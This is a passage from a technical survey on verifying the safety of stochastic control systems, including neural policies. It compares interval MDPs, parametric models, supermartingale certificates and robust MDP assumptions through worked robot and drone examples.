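Merging replaces a new cell with an earlier one that contains it, which usually saves time but loosens the bound. For the cruise control, the bound ranges from 0.031 to 0.62 depending on the settings. The true probability is at most 0.031, so nearly all of the 0.62 bound comes from the cells, not the policy.

The short horizons are the main limitation. The step counts in the table are typically the largest the tool could check within three hours, and it spent most of that time building the interval MDP.

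Bacci and Parker's 2020 method handles deterministic policies whose actions fail with a known probability, so each piece has exact probabilities and the model is an ordinary MDP.

### An unknown mass makes the intervals wider

*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) considers a drone that flies in gusty wind and whose mass is only known to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. The drone's next state is written as the sum of a prediction based on an assumed mass, an error due to the difference between the true and assumed mass, and a random disturbance from the wind. Weather data can provide probabilities for the gusts, but the probability of each mass is unknown.

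Each gust can then lead to a set of possible next states, one for each mass. Suppose the whole set lies in a certain cell for 60% of gusts, and only part of it does for another 25%. The drone then reaches that cell with a probability between 0.6 and 0.85. This interval is 0.25 wide even if the engineer knows the drone's exact position and the exact distribution of the wind. Badings and colleagues estimate the intervals from wind samples, which widens them further.

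The resulting interval MDP also allows the mass to change at every step. Suppose the drone starts at rest, accelerates with a force of 5 newtons for one second and then brakes with the same force for one second. Without air resistance, it ends at rest whatever its mass. But if it weighs 0.75 kg while accelerating and 1.25 kg while braking, it gains 6.67 m/s and loses only 4 m/s, so it is still moving at 2.67 m/s. A bound based on this model must hold even for a drone that cannot stop reliably.

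Badings and colleagues use the method to construct controllers, not to check neural policies. With a stated confidence, it guarantees a minimum probability of reaching a goal safely for every possible mass. The thesis *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) also uses interval MDPs for continuous systems with unknown parameters, and treats parametric MDPs in a separate part.

Knowing the formula for the dynamics is valuable even if it contains an unknown mass. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) assumes no formula and estimates the transition probabilities between cells from data. The error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)), where n is the amount of data and d is the number of state variables. Halving the error therefore takes about 32 times as much data with two state variables and 512 times as much with six, compared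 with four times as much when estimating a single slip probability.

### Splitting the mass range

An engineer could recover part of the dependency by splitting the range of masses and building a separate interval MDP for each piece. With four equal pieces, the drone's mass can change by at most 0.125 kg between steps, and the largest speed left after braking drops from 2.67 to 0.95 m/s.

For finite chains, splitting the parameter range makes the bound approach the true worst case. With a continuous state space, splitting only makes it approach the bound for a known mass. That bound is still too high because of the cells, so the engineer has to shrink them too. Splitting also multiplies the computation time, and a single model for the cruise control took up to three hours. No published work appears to do this for a neural policy.

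The closest approach keeps the parameter as a symbol. Peruffo and Abate (2021), in *Formal Abstraction and Synthesis of Parametric Stochastic Processes*, turn a continuous process with parameters into a finite parametric Markov model and relate the two sets of parameters. They can then use parameter synthesis for finite models and account for the error that the cells introduce. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, know of no other earlier method for parametric MDPs with continuous states and note that Peruffo and Abate's method only covers properties with a step limit.

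An unknown probability should be easier to keep as a parameter than an unknown mass. In Bacci and Parker's 2020 method, the probability that an action fails appears directly on the transitions and does not affect the shape of the cells. If that probability were an unknown p, the same construction would give a parametric MDP with the same p in every cell, and parameter lifting could verify it over a range of p. An unknown mass changes where the drone can go, and therefore the cells themselves. This is an inference from how the two methods work, and nobody seems to have tested it.

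### Making the parameter part of the state

Mallik and Žikelić add the parameters to the state, a construction they call parameter flattening. A state of the new model is a pair (s, u), where s is the original state and u contains the parameter values. Each step changes s as before and leaves u unchanged, so no dependency is lost. The result is an MDP without parameters, and they prove that the construction preserves the probability of every property.

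Dividing these pairs into cells would bring the problem back. Since u never changes, a run that starts in one range of u stays there, but the model no longer records the exact value of u within that range. This is the same as building one interval MDP for each piece of the parameter range.

Mallik and Žikelić therefore use a supermartingale certificate, which requires no cells. It is a function V(s, u) that gives every pair a number, which we can think of as a level of danger. To prove that a system fails with probability at most λ, V has to meet four conditions for every u in the region:

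- V is never negative in any state the system can reach.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/λ in every failure state.
- Wherever V is at most 1/λ, its average after the next step is no higher than its current value.

These conditions work for the same reason that a gambler rarely gets rich in a fair game. If a gambler starts with at most 1 euro, cannot go into debt and gains nothing on average, the probability of ever reaching 1/λ euros is at most λ. This bound holds however long the gambler plays, so the certificate covers runs of any length.

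The robot on the path has such a certificate for λ = 0.2. Let V be five times the probability of falling. V is then 5 after a fall, 5q at the edge, 5(1−p)q on the ledge, 5p(1−p)q on the path and 0 on safe ground. The average of V after each step equals its current value. On the path V is at most 0.875, so this single function proves the 20% limit for the whole region without splitting it.

A certificate that did not depend on p and q would fail, because it would have to be at least 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 at the edge, 0.7 × 3.5 = 2.45 on the ledge and 0.6 × 2.45 = 1.47 on the path, where it may be at most 1. Multiplying 1.47 by λ gives 0.294, which is the bound from the interval chain.

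### A robot in a steady crosswind

The same conditions work for continuous states. Suppose a robot follows the centre line of a ridge, with a drop 5 metres away on either side. A steady crosswind shifts the point where it would settle to u metres from the centre, where u is unknown but lies between −1 and 1. The robot steers imprecisely, so each step multiplies its distance from this point by a random factor r, drawn evenly from −1.5 to 1.5:

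s′ = u + r(s − u)

A negative r means that the robot overshoots to the other side. It starts on the centre line, at s = 0.

The function V(s, u) = (s − u)² is a certificate for λ = 1/16. It is never negative, and at the start it equals u², which is at most 1. At either drop, the robot is at least 4 metres from the settling point, so V is at least 16. r² averages 0.75, so each step reduces V by a quarter on average. The robot therefore falls with probability at most 6.25%, for every wind in the range and however long it walks.

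This proof depends on the wind staying the same. An opponent who could change u at every step, even slightly, could keep the robot from settling, and the robot would eventually fall with probability 1. Without a step limit, splitting the range of u into pieces and letting u vary within each piece would therefore never give a useful bound, however narrow the pieces.

### Finding a certificate automatically

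The algorithm of Mallik and Žikelić starts with two polynomials whose coefficients are unknown, one for V and one for a set that contains all reachable states. The conditions have to hold for infinitely many states and parameter values, so the algorithm uses theorems about positive polynomials to turn them into a finite set of equations and inequalities for the coefficients. An SMT solver then searches for coefficients that satisfy them.

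Searching for a polynomial certificate requires the dynamics, the policy and the sets of states and parameters to be expressible with polynomials. The random disturbances can have almost any distribution, as long as their moments are known up to the degree of the polynomials. The search can fail at a low degree even if a certificate of higher degree exists.

If the solver finds no certificate for a box of parameters, the algorithm tries to prove the opposite property. If that also fails, the algorithm halves the box along its longest side. Each piece gets its own certificate, which can still depend on the parameter values within the piece.

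The experiments cover three variants of a one-dimensional random walk, each with at most two parameters. The walker starts between 2 and 3 and chooses a step of up to 0.6, to which the model adds a drift u₁ and a random disturbance scaled by u₂. The task is to find the parameter values for which some strategy reaches 90 with probability at least 0.9.

The tool classified 87.5% of the parameter space in 83 seconds for one variant and 177 seconds for another, using the faster of two solvers. For the third variant, it classified 85% in 91 seconds, but neither solver reached 87.5% within 15 minutes. These times are long for a system with one state variable, given that the machine had 72 virtual cores.

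The published examples are also easier than they look. To prove that a system reaches a target, V has to fall by some minimum amount on average at every step until the system gets there. For u₂ = 1 and u₁ between 0.25 and 0.5, the tool found the valid certificate 0.5u₁ − 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴s, together with the strategy of always choosing 0.6. But the walker advances by at least 0.1 at every step, so it is certain to reach 90, and replacing 0.5u₁ with a constant would work just as well.

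In a second example, u₁ lies between −0.25 and −0.125, and the walker is said to stay at or below 90 with probability at least 0.1, whatever it chooses. This is false for the dynamics as printed, because a walker that always chooses 0.6 moves up by at least 0.1 per step on average and passes 90 with probability above 99%. The error may be a misprint in the model, but the example cannot serve as evidence for the safety certificates.

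### Does a neural policy fit?

The theory covers neural policies that always choose the same action in a given state, because its definitions allow practically any policy of this kind. The policies that Mallik and Žikelić construct may depend on the drift u, as if the walker could measure it. A trained policy usually cannot measure u, but the conditions still apply directly to the process that results from fixing the policy, because no choices remain.

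The algorithm does not cover neural policies in general, and Mallik and Žikelić tested none. A network of the kind used for the cruise control is linear while the same neurons are active, so an engineer could in principle treat each combination of active neurons as a separate case. But two layers of 64 neurons have up to 2¹²⁸ combinations. Even if only a tiny fraction occur, that would probably be far too many for a solver that takes minutes on a random walk. Replacing the network with a polynomial and treating the difference as an extra disturbance might be more practical, if the difference is small.

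A second neural network could also serve as the certificate. Badings and colleagues mention that Žikelić and others learn a policy and a neural certificate together for systems with known parameters. After flattening, u would be another input to the certificate network, while the policy network would still receive only s. One would then have to prove that the certificate network meets the conditions for every state and parameter value, which would become harder with each additional parameter.

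## What if the parameter is not shared or not constant?

The proof for the robot on the ridge holds only if the crosswind is steady. Every parametric certificate relies on a similar assumption, because a parameter has the same value in every state and throughout the run. Suppose the engineer is wrong about the wet surface, and the robot slips with probability 0.6 on the path but only 0.3 on the ledge. With q = 0.7, it falls with probability 0.294, although the worst case in the parametric certificate was 0.175.

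Both slip probabilities lie in the certified range from 0.3 to 0.6, so checking each place against that range would not reveal the problem. The interval chain allows this combination, and its bound of 0.294 remains valid. The main argument for intervals is that their bounds hold even if an assumed dependency is false, although they are less precise if it is real. A false dependency can also be harmless. If the two values were swapped, the robot would fall with probability 0.084.

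### Static and dynamic uncertainty

In a robust MDP, an imaginary opponent chooses the transition probabilities from a given set. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) separate two questions about this opponent in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The first, about rectangularity, is whether its choices in different states depend on each other. The second is whether its earlier choices restrict its later ones. On this second question, Iyengar (2002) distinguishes two models in *Robust dynamic programming*. In the static model, the opponent must use the same probabilities every time the agent takes a given action in a given state. In the dynamic model, it may choose new ones at each visit. Nilim and El Ghaoui call these models stationary and time-varying in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*.

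These models correspond to the two readings of an interval chain described earlier, and neither requires the path and the ledge to share a slip probability. As with interval chains, the two often give the same result. Iyengar proves that their worst-case expected rewards are equal if the uncertainty is rectangular and the policy is memoryless.

When the policy has memory, the two models can give different results. In an example from *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), an agent starts left or right with equal probability, and both routes lead to the same state. The next move has an uncertain probability p. Because the policy's later actions depend on the route, its expected score is p/2 after a left start and 1/2 + (1−p)/2 after a right start. Any fixed p gives an average of 0.5. If p can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and may depend on the route, the worst average is 0.45.

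A parameter can also be the same in every state at any one moment but change over time, like the weather. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that the worst case then depends on what the opponent observes when choosing the parameter's value. If the opponent sees the current state first, the dependency between states no longer limits the opponent, and the worst case is the same as with rectangular uncertainty.

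Real weather does not depend on what the robot does. Suppose the robot turns left or right with equal probability, and falls if it slips on the left or takes a full step on the right. An opponent who sees the turn can choose a slip probability of 0.6 on the left and 0.3 on the right, so the robot falls with probability 0.65. An opponent who does not see the turn must choose one value for both sides, and the robot falls with probability 0.5 whatever that value is.

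Such an opponent can still exploit timing. The original robot is always on the path in the first step and can be on the ledge only in the second, so a slip probability that drops from 0.6 to 0.3 between the steps gives 0.294 again. In a more extreme example from Grand-Clément, an agent has two states and earns a reward whenever it stays where it is. An opponent who pushes it towards each state in turn reduces the reward to zero, whereas with fixed probabilities the agent stays where it is at least half the time from the second step on.

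### Which assumption fits which situation?

The right model depends on the cause of the uncertainty:

| Cause | Same everywhere? | Same throughout a run? | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect, such as a misshapen wheel | Yes | Yes | One shared parameter |
| Local floor conditions | No | Yes | Intervals, or one parameter per zone |
| Wear on the wheels | Yes | No, it changes slowly | A parameter that is part of the state |
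| Rain that lasts all day | Yes, if all places are equally exposed | Yes | One shared parameter, with a new value each day |
| Passing showers and gusts | No | No | Intervals |

Iyengar suggests comparing how fast the system runs with how fast its conditions change. A driver may take so long to return to the same junction that traffic conditions have changed, so it can make sense to let the opponent choose again. A data network operates much faster, and its conditions may hardly change between two visits to the same node.

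A model that allows impossible changes may produce absurd results. Iyengar describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The probability of red is 1/3. But if the model lets the number of blue balls change between the two announcements, this probability can be anywhere from 1/9 to 1.

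Intervals are also easier to compute with, and not only for reachability. Suilen and colleagues report a result by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) that finding a fixed policy's worst-case discounted reward under static uncertainty is NP-hard if states may depend on each other.

### Models between the two extremes

An engineer who doubts that p is the same everywhere can divide the environment into zones, each with its own parameter, and keep the dependency within each zone. Take the robot that falls after five pairs of a slip and a full step, and suppose each pair happens in its own zone. The worst case is still 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, because p(1−p) is at most 0.25 in every zone. The certificate now also covers surfaces that differ between zones. The bound rises to the interval bound of 1.3% only if every slip and every step has a separate zone.

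Another option is a shared value plus a small local deviation. Let the shared p lie between 0.3 and 0.6, and let the slip probability at each place differ from it by at most 0.02. Local values can then range from 0.28 to 0.62. In the worst case, p is 0.5, and the robot slips with probability 0.52 on the path and 0.48 on the ledge. It then falls with probability 0.52 × 0.52 × 0.7, or 18.9%. Cutting the local values off at 0.3 and 0.6 would not change this maximum, because both worst-case values lie within those limits. The fall probability stays within the 20% threshold for deviations of up to about 0.034.

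Splitting the region works here too. If a piece restricts p to [a, b], all local values lie in [a − 0.02, b + 0.02], so an interval chain with these limits gives a sound bound. Proving the 20% threshold takes eight pieces instead of four. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) covers one model in which every probability may deviate independently from a known value by at most ε, and a separate model in which transitions share parameters.

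To model wear, an engineer can make the parameter part of the state, as in parameter flattening, but let it change. If p changes by at most 0.02 per step, the robot's worst case is p = 0.51 on the path and p = 0.49 on the ledge, which gives 18.2%. For a larger chain, the engineer could divide the range of p into 15 cells of width 0.02. In each step, the opponent picks a value in the current cell and may then move to a neighbouring one. This multiplies the number of states by up to 15. For the robot, it gives 18.9% rather than 18.2%, because the model does not record where p lies within its cell. The benefit shrinks over longer distances, because p can cross its whole range in 15 steps.

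*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) limits the number of deviations instead of their size. Suppose the robot's normal values are p = 0.45 and q = 0.65, and each place can deviate within its original interval. The worst-case probability of falling is 16.1% with no deviations, 21.5% with one, 27.3% with two and 29.4% with all three. If deviations are independent, a formula gives a suitable limit. For 1,000 states that each deviate with probability 1%, it gives a limit of 21, which holds with probability at least 99%. The formula is unsuitable for rain because rain affects many places at once.

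The computation is easy if the limit applies to steps, because the number of remaining deviations can be included in the state. This suits a helicopter that may meet one or two storms. It suits a robot with a permanently slippery spot in its path less well, because every crossing counts as another deviation. Mannor and colleagues prove that finding a good policy is NP-hard if the limit applies to states and the opponent chooses those states in advance.

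Some dependencies do not change the worst case. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, consider models in which every state's transition probabilities are a known mixture of a few unknown distributions over next states. They show that, for a memoryless policy and discounted rewards that do not depend on the next state, treating states and actions as independent gives the exact worst case if the unknown distributions can vary independently of each other. This is because the same choice of each distribution is then the worst in every state. The robot's slips do not fit this pattern, because a slip on the path and a slip on the ledge lead to different states.

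### What an empty confidence region reveals

Data can sometimes show that an assumed dependency is false. Suppose that in the earlier test, the robot had slipped 240 times in 400 trials on the path and 120 times in 400 on the ledge. The separate intervals would be [0.517, 0.683] and [0.217, 0.383]. No single p lies in both, so the confidence region for a shared p is empty.

Schnitzer and colleagues point out that if the parametric model is right, the region is empty with probability at most δ, so an empty region is evidence against the model at significance level δ, which is 5% here. The engineer can still use the separate intervals, whose guarantee does not require a shared p. They give a valid bound of 39.2%, but this is much too high for the 20% threshold.

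The engineer must run this test before pooling the counts. Pooling gives 360 slips in 800 trials, as in the original test, so the region is not empty and verification again gives a bound of 18.2%. But at the observed frequencies, the robot falls with probability 27.3%. The interval chain built from the pooled counts also gives a bound that is too low, 22.4%. Because Schnitzer and colleagues pool first, their test can detect conflicts between different expressions but not between places that share the same expression.

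The region can be nonempty even when the model is wrong. Suppose the robot slips 212 times on the path and 148 times on the ledge. The intervals overlap only between 0.447 and 0.453, and verification over this range gives a bound of 18.2%. If the true probabilities equal the observed frequencies, the robot falls with probability 21.7%, so the 20% certificate is false. The region is small because the data nearly contradict the model, not because they determine p precisely.

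The test also compares only averages. If the path is icier in the morning and the ledge is icier in the afternoon, the robot may still slip 45% of the time on average in each place. The region is then not empty, even though the robot could fall with probability 0.294 in the morning.

Averaging over different conditions can also make an interval wrong. Suppose a surface has a slip probability of 0.3 in half of the 400 trials and 0.6 in the other half. The resulting interval is about [0.37, 0.53], which contains neither value. Nilim and El Ghaoui note that accurate confidence sets are much easier to obtain for constant probabilities. They compute the sets under that assumption, then let the opponent vary the probabilities within them. This protects against a changing surface only if the sets include its lowest and highest slip probabilities.

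### Transitions missing from the model

Neither kind of model covers an event that the engineer left out. In both of the robot's chains, a slip on the path leads to the ledge. If the robot can also slide from the path straight over the edge, no value of p and no choice of probabilities within the intervals represents this. A missing transition may lead to a state outside the induced chain, where nobody has run the policy network.

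Observing even one unlisted event refutes the model. If 400 trials in each of the robot's three places produce none, then with 95% confidence the probability of such an event is at most about 1% per step in every place. Even if every such event ended in a fall, the worst case over the original region would rise only from 17.5% to 19.3%, because the robot takes fewer than two steps on average.

The same allowance is useless for a longer mission, because a 1% chance of an unlisted event in each step gives a 63% chance of at least one in 100 steps.
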